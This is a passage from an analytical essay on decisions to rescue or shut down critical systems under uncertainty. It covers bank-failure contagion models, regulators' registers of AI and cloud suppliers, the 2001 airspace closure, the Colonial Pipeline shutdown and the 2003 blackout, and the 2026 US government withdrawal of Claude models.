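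The Credit Suisse case also provides little evidence about what happens if officials let a large bank collapse, because both options would have kept Credit Suisse open with public support. The choice affected who bore the losses and whether Switzerland was left with one very large bank instead of two.

### The sceptics' case

Kaufman doubted that bank failures often spread to sound banks. He accepted that banks fail in clusters, but thought this was mostly because they had made the same mistakes. When farm incomes, property values or oil prices fall, many of the banks whose loans depended on them fail together. One failure may lead depositors to suspect similar banks, but Kaufman and Scott argue that depositors soon learn to tell the solvent banks from the insolvent ones.

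The historical evidence comes mainly from the United States. A survey of 2,955 national bank failures between 1865 and 1936 listed 4,449 causes, and runs or a loss of public confidence made up less than 5 percent of them. Studies of the Depression, including work on the Chicago runs of June 1932, found that solvent banks rarely failed because depositors ran. After bad news about one bank, the share prices of sound banks usually recovered within a day or two.

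The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cause such as "local financial distress" may include the effects of other banks' failures. The studies of individual banks are more convincing, but even they don't show how much a run harms businesses that cannot access their money for a few weeks.

In *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, Kaufman (1996) argued that policies meant to prevent contagion do more harm than contagion itself. Before deposit insurance, a run could force an insolvent bank to close before its losses grew. Insurance stopped most runs, which allowed regulators to leave such banks open. American savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans, had a combined shortfall of about $25 billion in 1983. By the time the government finished closing the insolvent ones in 1995, the cost to taxpayers was about $160 billion.

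This is good evidence against leaving insolvent firms open for years, but it doesn't show that a short rescue during a panic does more harm than good. Kaufman recognized one situation in which runs threaten the whole system. If depositors trust no bank and take their money out in cash, banks everywhere must sell assets at once, and prices collapse unless the central bank supplies enough money. He thought this was rare, but an official who supports rescue could reply that the weekend of the decision may be one of those occasions.

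Kaufman and Scott also suggest that American bank failures have done little damage in recent decades partly because the FDIC usually gives depositors quick access to their money. In many other countries, depositors have had to wait months or years. Continental's uninsured creditors faced a similar wait, so the mild effects of most American failures are a poor guide to what would have happened in 1984.

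Todd and Thomson question where the fear came from. They quote Irvine Sprague, a former FDIC director, on a 1980 meeting about First Pennsylvania. Officials argued that its failure would bring down the banks it dealt with and lead to an international crisis. Sprague recalled that this domino theory "had never been tested", but it dominated the discussion. The same theory helped justify the much larger rescue of Continental four years later.

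Officials let Lehman Brothers fail in 2008, and a worldwide panic followed. People usually cite this as evidence that the theory that large failures spread has been tested. Even if Lehman's failure caused most of the panic, one case can show that a large failure can spread, but not how often that happens.

### Why the rescued cases cannot settle the question

A needless rescue looks just like a necessary one, so the natural alternative to studying rescued firms is to study firms that officials allowed to fail. But officials are more likely to let a firm fail if they think its failure will do little harm, so these firms are not typical.

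Suppose 100 large firms get into trouble. Officials rescue 32 and let 68 fail, and four of those failures spread. The table compares two possible explanations.

| | Officials are good at spotting danger | Officials cannot spot danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued firms whose failure would have spread | 16 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Unrescued firms whose failure did spread | 4 of 68 | 4 of 68 |

Researchers can observe only the bottom row, which is the same in both cases. If they took the 68 failures as typical, they would conclude that about 6 percent of failures spread. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is 20 percent for all 100 firms and 50 percent for the rescued ones. If the second is right, it is about 6 percent for both rescued and unrescued firms, and 30 of the 32 rescues were needless. More cases of the same kind would not help, because officials would still have chosen which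 firms to rescue.

American banks show how strong this selection can be. From 1986 to 1991, failed banks had average assets of about $65 million when the FDIC paid only insured depositors, and about $200 million when it also protected uninsured depositors. The 1991 law made such protection less common, and in the next three years uninsured depositors went unprotected in 62 percent of failures, up from 19 percent. But no very large bank failed in that period, so the change provided little evidence about the failures officials fear most.

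Failures are more informative when officials allowed them for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they looked. Penn Square's failure in 1982 comes close to this. Isaac recalled being told that the consequences could reach far beyond Oklahoma City, and he and his colleagues let the bank fail even though they expected the damage to spread. The law barred the FDIC from arranging a merger likely to cost more than paying off the insured depositors, and a merger would have exposed it to billions of dollars in claims over Penn Square's loans. Isaac and his colleagues also thought the banks that had bought the loans should answer for their mistakes.

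Penn Square's failure spread to Continental, though slowly. News of the loans Continental had bought from Penn Square made American lenders wary, so Continental came to depend on foreign lenders, who began the run on it in 1984. Whether this was contagion is debatable, because Continental had chosen the bad loans, and they would have been bad whatever happened to Penn Square. But if Penn Square had been merged with another bank, Continental might have been able to make the FDIC buy back some of the loans, and investors might have learned of the problem more gradually.

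Another approach is to study the period before governments routinely protected depositors. Kaufman calculates that an average of 0.91 percent of American banks failed each year from 1870 to 1913, compared with 1.09 percent from 1914 to 1994, after the creation of the Federal Reserve. Before 1914, banks failed slightly less often than other businesses. The pre-1914 figures are largely unaffected by officials choosing which banks to save. But Kaufman notes that bank failures in that period varied more from year to year than other business failures. The average can therefore be low even if a few years were very bad, which is the pattern contagion would produce.

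Banks have also changed since then. Kaufman points out that they used to hold much more capital, so they could absorb larger losses from each other's failures. Withdrawals were also slower. Todd and Thomson estimated in 1990 that Citibank would have needed up to 43,000 working days across its branches to pay out its domestic deposits in cash, but electronic transfers could have emptied the whole bank in a day or two.

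## Whether the spread can be estimated before the decision

Officials can't learn from past failures how often failures spread, but they may be able to estimate how far one particular failure would spread. They could start from the firm's accounts and, if they had one, a map of who owes money to whom. Some economists think such calculations can put useful bounds on estimates of the damage. Others think that in a closely connected system, officials may be unable to determine the damage even after reading every contract.

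### A limit on direct losses

*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) derives a limit on direct losses that officials could calculate without a map of the debts between banks. The calculation uses three figures for the failing bank: its outside assets *c* (everything it owns except claims on other banks), its net worth *w*, and the share *b* of its debts that it owes to other banks.

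If the outside assets lose value, the owners bear the first *w* of the loss and the creditors bear the rest. The bank can't lose more than *c* on these assets, so the creditors bear at most *c* − *w*, of which other banks bear at most *b*(*c* − *w*). A bank fails when its losses exceed its net worth. The first bank therefore can't make a whole group of banks fail through direct losses if their combined net worth is more than *b*(*c* − *w*).

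If *c* is 100, *w* is 8 and *b* is 0.3, the limit is 0.3 × 92, or 27.6. If the other banks have a net worth of 8 each, the bank might bring down three of them, with a combined net worth of 24, but not four, with a combined 32. To bring down even one, it would have to lose about 35 percent of its outside assets. In the worst failure that the FDIC compared with Continental Illinois, about 23 percent of assets were lost. If this bank's creditors lost 23, other banks would bear 6.9 of it, less than the net worth of any one of them.

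The figure of 27.6 limits which banks can fail, but later write-downs can add up to more than that if the failed banks also owe money to each other, because each write-down reduces what the next bank can pay. The limit on failures still holds because somebody has to bear the original loss. If the first bank loses everything, its owners lose 8, and its depositors and other outside creditors lose at least (1 − *b*)(*c* − *w*), or 64.4. That leaves at most 27.6 of the original 100 to wipe out the owners of other banks, however the debts between the banks are arranged.

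Glasserman and Young estimated these figures for the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test. On average, the limit was 3.2 times the bank's own net worth. American banks had borrowed only about half as much relative to their net worth, so direct losses were even less likely to spread among them.

These results support the view that better information could remove much of the uncertainty, since officials can usually get the three figures within a weekend. If the failing bank has overstated its net worth and *w* is really zero, the limit rises only from 27.6 to 30. But an error about the other banks matters a great deal, because the calculation assumes that only the first bank has suffered a shock. If the others hold the same bad loans, as the Irish banks did in 2008, their combined net worth might be 16 instead of 32, and all four could fail.

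The limit also applies to net worth, not the number of banks, so a loss of 27.6 could wipe out 27 small banks with a net worth of 1 each.

Glasserman and Young also compared two ways several banks might fail. They took one of the five largest European banks and two others from the top 50. Unless those two were near the bottom of the list, all three banks were more likely to fail from their own separate losses than because the large bank brought down the other two. This is reassuring for someone designing rules in a quiet year, but less useful during a rescue decision, when the large bank is already failing and officials want to know what will happen next. The result can also reverse if losses have a fat tail, because one enormous loss may then be more likely than several moderate ones.

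The calculation covers only debts that a failing bank doesn't repay. It leaves out forced sales, runs, lenders who stop lending, and the cost of bankruptcy. It also leaves out the losses that banks book when a borrower looks less likely to pay. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that these losses made up about two thirds of banks' losses from weak counterparties in the 2007–2009 crisis, and actual defaults only a third. They conclude that simple domino effects are limited and that a large cascade needs some other channel. An official who has calculated the limit has therefore ruled out a disaster caused by unpaid debts alone, but not the kind that William McDonough feared most when LTCM was failing.

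### Small errors and circular debts

However, *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) found that small errors in what a regulator knows about the contracts between banks can lead to large errors in the estimated probability that the whole system defaults.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Bank A fails, and its creditors lose 60 percent of what it owes them. According to the officials' records, A owes bank B 9.9, so B loses 5.94 and survives with its net worth of 6 almost gone. In fact A owes B 10.1, so B loses 6.06 and fails. Bank C has lent B 20. If B's creditors also lose 60 percent, C loses 12, which is more than its net worth of 10, and C fails too. Because of a 2 percent error in the record of one contract, the officials expected one failure when there were three.

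This could not happen in Glasserman and Young's basic model, where a failed bank hands over everything it has. B is short by only 0.06, so it would pay C almost in full. In the example, however, B's failure destroys far more value than its shortfall. Stiglitz, in slides also titled *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, makes the same distinction, saying that the number of defaults and the way debts connect the banks matter once defaults have a cost of their own. Glasserman and Young added bankruptcy costs to a later version of their calculation and found that the costs had to be quite large to have much effect on expected losses.

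Which assumption is better depends on how quickly creditors get their money. In *Interconnectedness as a source of uncertainty in systemic risk*, Roukny, Battiston and Stiglitz (2018) assume that creditors recover only part of it in the short run, because selling a bankrupt firm's assets involves long legal settlements. That is realistic for a bank that suddenly stops making payments, even if its creditors eventually recover 97 cents on the dollar.

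Researchers can sometimes get detailed records of debts. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* mapped 50,159 firms and banks in Austria, along with all the debts between banks and about 80 percent of what firms owed to banks. Some banks and firms with assets of less than €1 billion were important to the whole system, mainly because of their position in the network, so an official who looked only at size would have missed them.

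Such records are rare, partly because they are private. Cimini, Squartini and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic Risk Analysis on Reconstructed Economic and Financial Networks*, proposed a way to fill the gaps. Their method generates many networks that fit the known features of each institution and the number of connections that a few of them have, then takes the average as an estimate of the real network. This average is helpful for comparing one year with another, but if a 2 percent error can decide whether C fails, it may be a poor forecast for the real network.

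Even complete data on who owes whom may not be enough to estimate the spread. Roukny and colleagues show that the same data can allow more than one outcome if the debts run in a circle. Suppose two banks each have a net worth of 10 and have each lent the other 20. If either fails, the other initially recovers 60 percent of its loan and so loses 8. Now suppose each bank loses 6 on its outside assets, leaving it with a net worth of 4. Both banks survive if both loans are repaid in full, but if either fails, the other loses more than its remaining net worth and fails too.

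| For each bank | If both survive | If both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on outside assets | 6 | 6 |
| Loss on the loan to the other bank | 0 | 8 |
| Net worth left out of 10 | 4 | −4 |

Each column is internally consistent. If the first bank survives, the second gets its money back and survives, which in turn allows the first to survive. If the first fails, the second loses 14 and fails, which in turn causes the first to fail. The accounts and contracts are the same in both cases, so officials can't tell from them which outcome to expect.

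The probability of a joint failure is then uncertain as well. Suppose each bank's outside assets may gain or lose up to 10, with every amount equally likely and the two banks' results independent. No loss is larger than a bank's net worth, so in the favourable case neither bank ever fails. In the unfavourable case both fail whenever both lose more than 2, which has a probability of (8/20)², or 16 percent. The probability of a joint failure is therefore anything from 0 to 16 percent, depending on which outcome occurs when both are possible. In the earlier example, a rescue broke even when the chance of spread was about 4 percent. Even with perfect data on these two banks, an official would not know whether the chance was above or below that figure.

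For two identical banks like these, the gap between the two answers is (*L*/*W*)², where *L* is what each loses if the other fails and *W* is the width of the range of possible results, here 20. If the lenders hold enough collateral to recover everything, *L* is zero and the gap disappears. It also disappears if the contracts let the two banks cancel their debts against each other.

This kind of uncertainty arises only when debts form a circle. Roukny and colleagues prove that if every bank only lends or only borrows, just one outcome is consistent with the data. Officials can start with the banks that have lent to nobody, work out which of them fail, and then move on to their lenders, but a circle has no such bank to start from. More circles bring more uncertainty, so a ring of banks is easier to assess than a market in which one bank at the centre both lends to and borrows from all the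 others. Large financial centres look more like the second case.

Which outcome occurs may depend on what people believe. If the two banks and their lenders expect both banks to survive, they keep lending and both survive. If they expect a collapse, they hoard cash and sell assets, and the banks collapse. Roukny and colleagues point out that a regulator's actions can affect which outcome occurs, whether or not the regulator intends it.

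Better data therefore remove only part of the uncertainty. If the banks in a circle of debts are weak and slow to pay, officials can't calculate which outcome will follow. But they can reduce that problem in advance by requiring more collateral or by paying a failed bank's creditors quickly.

The spread also depends on the size of the first loss. Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz (2021), in *Bail-ins and Bail-outs*, note earlier findings that dense connections tend to reduce contagion after a small shock, because many banks share the loss, but can amplify a large one. The same map of connections can therefore support a reassuring or an alarming forecast, depending on the size of a loss that officials often don't know until months later.

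### What regulators know about AI suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to collect records of the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system.

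The supervisors named 19 suppliers in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as a mix of large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that, besides a supplier's size, the supervisors consider whether it supports essential financial activities and whether its customers have suitable alternatives.

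In early December 2026 the EU list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It covers some AI models indirectly, because banks can use models through the large cloud providers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the test for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the supervisors have set no date.

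Designation matters in an emergency because it lets supervisors inspect a company and demand information from it. But Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over American cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

Britain has a similar list of "critical third parties". *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those four companies came under financial oversight on 13 July. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that such suppliers can create new forms of systemic risk as financial firms depend on them more (International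 Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

An official cannot learn from either list how much of a bank's work would stop if a particular AI model disappeared. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board asked authorities to close the gaps in their data on how financial firms use AI. The firms may not be able to fill those gaps. In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published the same month, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

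Regulators have since asked banks directly about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from a cyberattack, according to a Reuters report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*. There is good reason to ask about suppliers in general, because outside companies caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

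All of this concerns finance. An AI system may also be embedded in hospitals, courts and water companies, which neither list covers.

### Dependence that no contract shows

Many organisations use an AI model through another company's software. Suppose a bank buys a fraud checker from one company, a customer chat service from another and a tool for reviewing contracts from a third. Its records list three suppliers, and losing any one would interrupt one kind of work. But all three products rely on the same model. If the developer withdraws that model, all three stop on the same day, although the bank has no contract with the developer and may not know its name.

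Business Quarter notes that financial firms have to consider this kind of dependence too. Under EU rules, they must list the subcontractors behind services that support critical or important functions, but they can list only those they know about. A supplier may also switch models between updates of the register.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the same problem in energy, water, transport and health care. In their account, an AI system's supply chain includes everything needed to build and run it, such as data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A fault in one of these can affect otherwise unconnected organisations, and a map of pipes and power lines would not show the connection. Some AI use is unrecorded because employees adopt tools without approval, for example to write code or find out why a machine has stopped.

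Even if officials could draw a complete map of who uses which model, they could not calculate a limit like Glasserman and Young's, because users of an AI system have nothing equivalent to net worth.

The limit for banks works because a loss of money is a fixed sum that creditors divide between them. The part that depositors bear cannot bring down another bank. Users of an AI system don't divide its loss. A thousand organisations can each lose the whole service at once, and one user's trouble doesn't reduce another's. The price of the service doesn't limit the harm either. A clinic that pays $300 a month for scheduling software could lose far more than that on the first morning without it.

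The closest equivalent to a bank's net worth is how long an organisation can keep working without the AI system. But this varies by task. A hospital might manage for weeks without help writing letters and for only an hour without help sorting emergency calls. Officials also can't add these times together as they can add net worth. Two banks with a net worth of 8 each have 16 between them, but two hospitals that can each cope for a day can still cope for only a day.

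Checking organisations one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose ten companies plan to move to the same second provider, which has room for only three. Each company would pass a test on its own, but if the first provider withdrew its system from all ten, seven would have no backup.

Circular dependence is possible here too. Suppose a cloud company uses an AI model to diagnose faults in its data centres, and the model runs in those same data centres. Each keeps the other going while both work, but if both stop, the engineers need the model to repair the data centres and the data centres to run the model. As with the two banks, a diagram of the connections is consistent with both running and with both staying down. The engineers might be able to restart by hand, but that depends on skills and instructions that no supplier register records.

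Officials could still learn a good deal before an emergency. A developer knows which companies pay for its model and how heavily they use it, and those companies know who buys their software. Officials could combine these records to find most of the organisations that a withdrawal would affect, though they would miss those where staff use the model without approval. They would then have to ask each organisation how long it could manage without the model, and one that had never tried could only guess.

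## When uncertainty made people shut a system down

Officials rescued LTCM and Continental Illinois partly because they could not tell what a failure would do. But unknown consequences do not always favour keeping a system running. The people in charge of air traffic, fuel and electricity have sometimes shut systems down when faced with similar uncertainty, and at least once they failed to when they should have.

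### US airspace, 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and another at 9:03. Controllers in New York from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages American air traffic, first closed their own airspace. The FAA also has a command centre that can send instructions to all its control facilities. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, the centre halted take-offs across the country at 9:25 while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so.

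At 9:42 the command centre learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the post, according to Humphries's US Air Force article *Decisions Decisions*.

Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and by 12:16 p.m. no commercial or private flights remained in the air, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). Airliners began flying again on 13 September.

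Sliney's staff knew that aircraft had hit three buildings and that a fourth flight, United 93, had reported a bomb on board. They did not know how many other planes had been hijacked, and some of what they heard was wrong. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that American 11 was heading for Washington, although it had crashed into the World Trade Center 35 minutes earlier. Controllers in Boston also wrongly suspected that a Delta flight had been hijacked. Sliney ordered every aircraft to land, so he did not have to work out which of the 4,500 were dangerous.

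As far as anyone knows, the order did not prevent an attack. Hijackers had seized United 93, the last of the four aircraft, about 15 minutes earlier, and they ignored the controllers. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after the passengers fought back. The Commission praised the order, although with hindsight it looks rather like a needless rescue.

The order was also less drastic than it sounds. Every aircraft has to land within hours anyway, and pilots and controllers are used to diverting flights to other airports, although doing it with all of them at once was unfamiliar.

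Sliney did not act at the first sign of trouble, despite the uncertainty. He told a 9/11 Commission hearing (2004) that he would have shut down "a lot sooner" if anyone had suggested that a hijacker could fly the aircraft. Controllers had no experience of that kind of hijacking.

The FAA handled another decision that morning much less well. At about 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93. The command centre replied that people well above the controllers had to decide. At 9:49 it reminded headquarters that somebody would need to decide within about ten minutes. Headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room", and it never requested the fighters.

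With much the same information, the FAA decided within minutes to ground all flights nationwide but could not decide whether to ask for fighters. One likely reason is that Sliney could give the landing order himself, while a request for fighters had to go to executives. Sending fighters after an airliner was also a graver step, because they might shoot it down with passengers aboard.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

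Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, through 5,500 miles of pipe. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had broken in and encrypted the company's business systems. The employee told the control-room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down.

In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told Congress that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped the entire pipeline by 6:10. The supervisor did not need permission, because everyone in the company, from the chief executive to field operators, may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk.

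The company ran its business on one computer network and controlled the pipeline with another. Staff did not know where the attack had started or whether the malware had reached the control network. Blount argued that, with so little information, shutting everything down was the surest way to contain the damage. A day earlier he had told senators that even a "one percent chance" that the attackers had reached the control network made the shutdown worthwhile, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

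A 1 percent chance that the control network is infected justifies stopping the pipeline only if operating it with an infected network would do at least 100 times as much harm as stopping. Blount did not estimate either harm, and the harm from a stop depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a stop does 1 unit of harm a day and operating with an infected network would do 300. The expected harm from carrying on is then 3 units, so a stop is worthwhile if it lasts less than three days.

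Colonial's pipeline was shut for more than five days, until the company began restarting it on the evening of Wednesday 12 May. By then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks, and nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel, according to one senator at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues. The shutdown had set off a run on petrol, much like the run on the Hong Kong cake shops.

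A month later, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control network. Blount added that the group responsible did not usually attack such networks. The shutdown may therefore have prevented nothing, but the supervisor could not have known that at dawn on Friday, and the company took days to find out how far the damage went.

Restarting the pipeline was far harder than stopping it. Colonial kept the pipeline under pressure to speed up the restart, and employees read the gauges by hand because their screens did not show the readings. They ran some small sections manually. Blount said that preparing to run the whole pipeline manually would have taken longer than repairing the computers, and that many of the people who knew how had retired.

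The federal pipeline regulator later alleged that Colonial had not tested its communication plan for manual operation. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a law firm's note on the allegation, quotes the regulator as describing an "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart that could have put the pipeline at greater risk. Colonial had practised responding to cyberattacks, but by this account it was poorly prepared to operate without its computers.

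Senators criticised Colonial for weak password security and questioned the $4.4 million ransom, but they hardly objected to the shutdown. One called disconnecting the control system an appropriate response. Blount had reason to defend his staff, so his praise for the decision is weak evidence that it was right. His account of what they did not know is more convincing, because he also admitted that nobody had found malware on the control network.

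### The blackout of August 2003

Electricity operators sometimes cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, a practice called load-shedding. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, did not shed load around Cleveland and Akron, and a local problem grew into one of the largest blackouts in North American history.

The 2003 blackout began when high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged in turn. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the decisive loss was the Sammis-Star line, at 16:05:57. FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before then. Within minutes of that loss, the failures had spread across the north-eastern United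 States and into Ontario.

The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The 1,500 megawatts would have been about 2.4 percent of the load eventually lost. If that load served as many people per megawatt as the rest, the operators would have had to cut off roughly 1.2 million people.

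On these figures, a small chance of a wide blackout was enough to justify a local blackout that was certain. The break-even probability is also about 2.4 percent, assuming that harm is proportional to the load lost, that both outages last equally long, and that shedding load is sure to prevent the wide blackout. It would be lower if the local outage were shorter, as it probably would have been.

The amount they needed to shed grew as the grid weakened. The task force found through modelling that shedding 1,000 megawatts or less would have saved Sammis-Star if FirstEnergy had acted before 15:41, when another important line failed. Waiting for more certainty would therefore have meant cutting off more people.

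FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the responsibility to shed load, but they did not realise they were in an emergency, and one thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". The operators' computer alarms had failed at 14:14, and for about an hour and a half they did not understand how much of the system they were losing. Other companies telephoned to warn them. At 15:42, the operator of a nuclear plant said he did not know how much longer the plant could keep going.

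Neighbouring grid operators had better information, but they too hesitated. They were considering a request to relieve one of the overloaded lines by cutting 350 megawatts of power transfers, when a typical request was for 25 to 50. The line failed while they were still checking why the request was so large. The task force concluded that the cut would have made little difference, because only load-shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the line.

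This case is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty made people keep a system running. FirstEnergy's operators carried on because nobody had recognised a reason to stop, which is the default for any system already running. They did not weigh a local blackout against a wider one and choose to risk the wider one.

Even if FirstEnergy's operators had recognised the emergency, they might have acted too slowly. They had not trained for one on a simulator. The company had few switches for cutting customers off remotely, and its plan for shedding load during power shortages involved sending staff out to do it. The industry's reliability body later required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes.

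On 2 July 1996, the failure of two lines in Idaho led to a blackout that affected 2 million people in the western United States, Canada and Mexico. The next day, similar conditions returned and the voltage around Boise began to collapse again, but an operator manually cut power to some customers and contained the disturbance. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force does not explain why the outcomes differed, but the danger was probably obvious after the previous day's blackout.

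Fear of blame could also discourage load-shedding. An operator who cuts off a million people on a summer afternoon causes obvious harm, and if the cut works, nobody sees the larger blackout it prevented. The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, because they might otherwise hesitate. It did not find that such fears had influenced FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

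The same fear encourages officials to rescue banks, so in both cases blame pushes people towards keeping things running.

### When uncertainty favours a stop

The table compares the three cases. The entries on blame are judgements about what people could reasonably have expected.

| | US airspace, 2001 | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Cleveland and Akron, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people do? | Stopped all flights | Stopped the whole pipeline | Left customers connected |
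| Was the hazard already visible? | Yes, three buildings had been hit | Partly: staff had seen the ransom note but not how far the malware had spread | Not to FirstEnergy's operators until about 15:45 |
| Could they reverse a stop? | Yes, within days | Yes, but it took more than five days | Yes, by reconnecting customers once the grid was stable |
| Did someone have standing authority? | Sliney could instruct every facility, but nobody had given this order before | Yes, every employee | Yes, the operators |
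| Had they rehearsed it? | Not on this scale, though diversions were routine | They had practised for cyberattacks, but had not fully prepared to run the pipeline by hand | No simulator training for emergencies |
| Who risked blame? | The FAA, mainly for another crash | The company, for an accident or for shortages | The operators for a deliberate cut; several organisations for a wider blackout |

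These cases tentatively suggest that uncertainty favours stopping a system when people can reverse the stop fairly soon and somebody clearly has the authority to order it. A reversible stop gives people time to learn more, just as a week of temporary support for a failing firm does. Clear authority matters because a good case for stopping is useless if the decision is still going up the chain of command when the danger arrives.

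But the table alone does not establish this pattern. The operators in Ohio had the authority to order a stop and could have reversed it, yet they did nothing. In these three cases, the clearest difference between when people acted and when they didn't is whether they could see the hazard. The evidence that authority mattered comes mainly from comparing Sliney's landing order with the request for fighters that nobody made, and those two decisions also differed in other ways.

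Officials can seldom restart a failed bank the way Colonial restarted its pipeline, which helps explain why the choice differs for banks. But a rescue can be just as hard to reverse, as Ireland's guarantee was. Uncertainty about the consequences is a reason to prefer whichever option, running or stopping, leaves people better able to change course later, provided it does not do too much harm in the meantime.

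That harm may outlast the shutdown. Reopening Colonial's pipeline could not have undone the harm to a patient whose ambulance had run out of fuel. Blount, the chief executive, said that ambulances and other emergency services were his main concern on the first day. But the supervisor had already stopped the pipeline by the time he was weighing these risks. An employee with the authority to stop a system may understand its safety well but know very little about the people who depend on it.

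These three cases were selected, so they can illustrate the pattern but not prove it. They are well known because the attacks, shortages or blackouts were so large, and a brief stop that caused little trouble would probably not have led to an official inquiry. Blount told senators about one earlier stop of the whole pipeline, which he had learned of only that week. It lasted a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date.

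## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

The US government forced two withdrawals of AI systems in 2026, both involving Claude models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. In February the government gave the armed forces six months to stop using Claude. In June it issued an order that cut customers off from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. These cases give some evidence of how well organisations cope without an AI system, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

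### The military phase-out of Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that Claude could not launch a weapon. Claude summarised and sorted large amounts of information, and was also part of the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

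Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing deployments. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

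Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September). Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the government's purchasing agency also ended an agreement through which civilian bodies, including the health department and national laboratories, had tried or adopted Claude.

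The war with Iran began just after Trump's order, and the military used Claude in it. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not want soldiers to lose important tools in the middle of major combat. But the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

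Estimates of how long the change would take ranged from minutes to 18 months because they covered different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model is simple. But the new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network, and staff have to rebuild whatever they had connected to the old one. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried, Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system would take 12 to 18 months.

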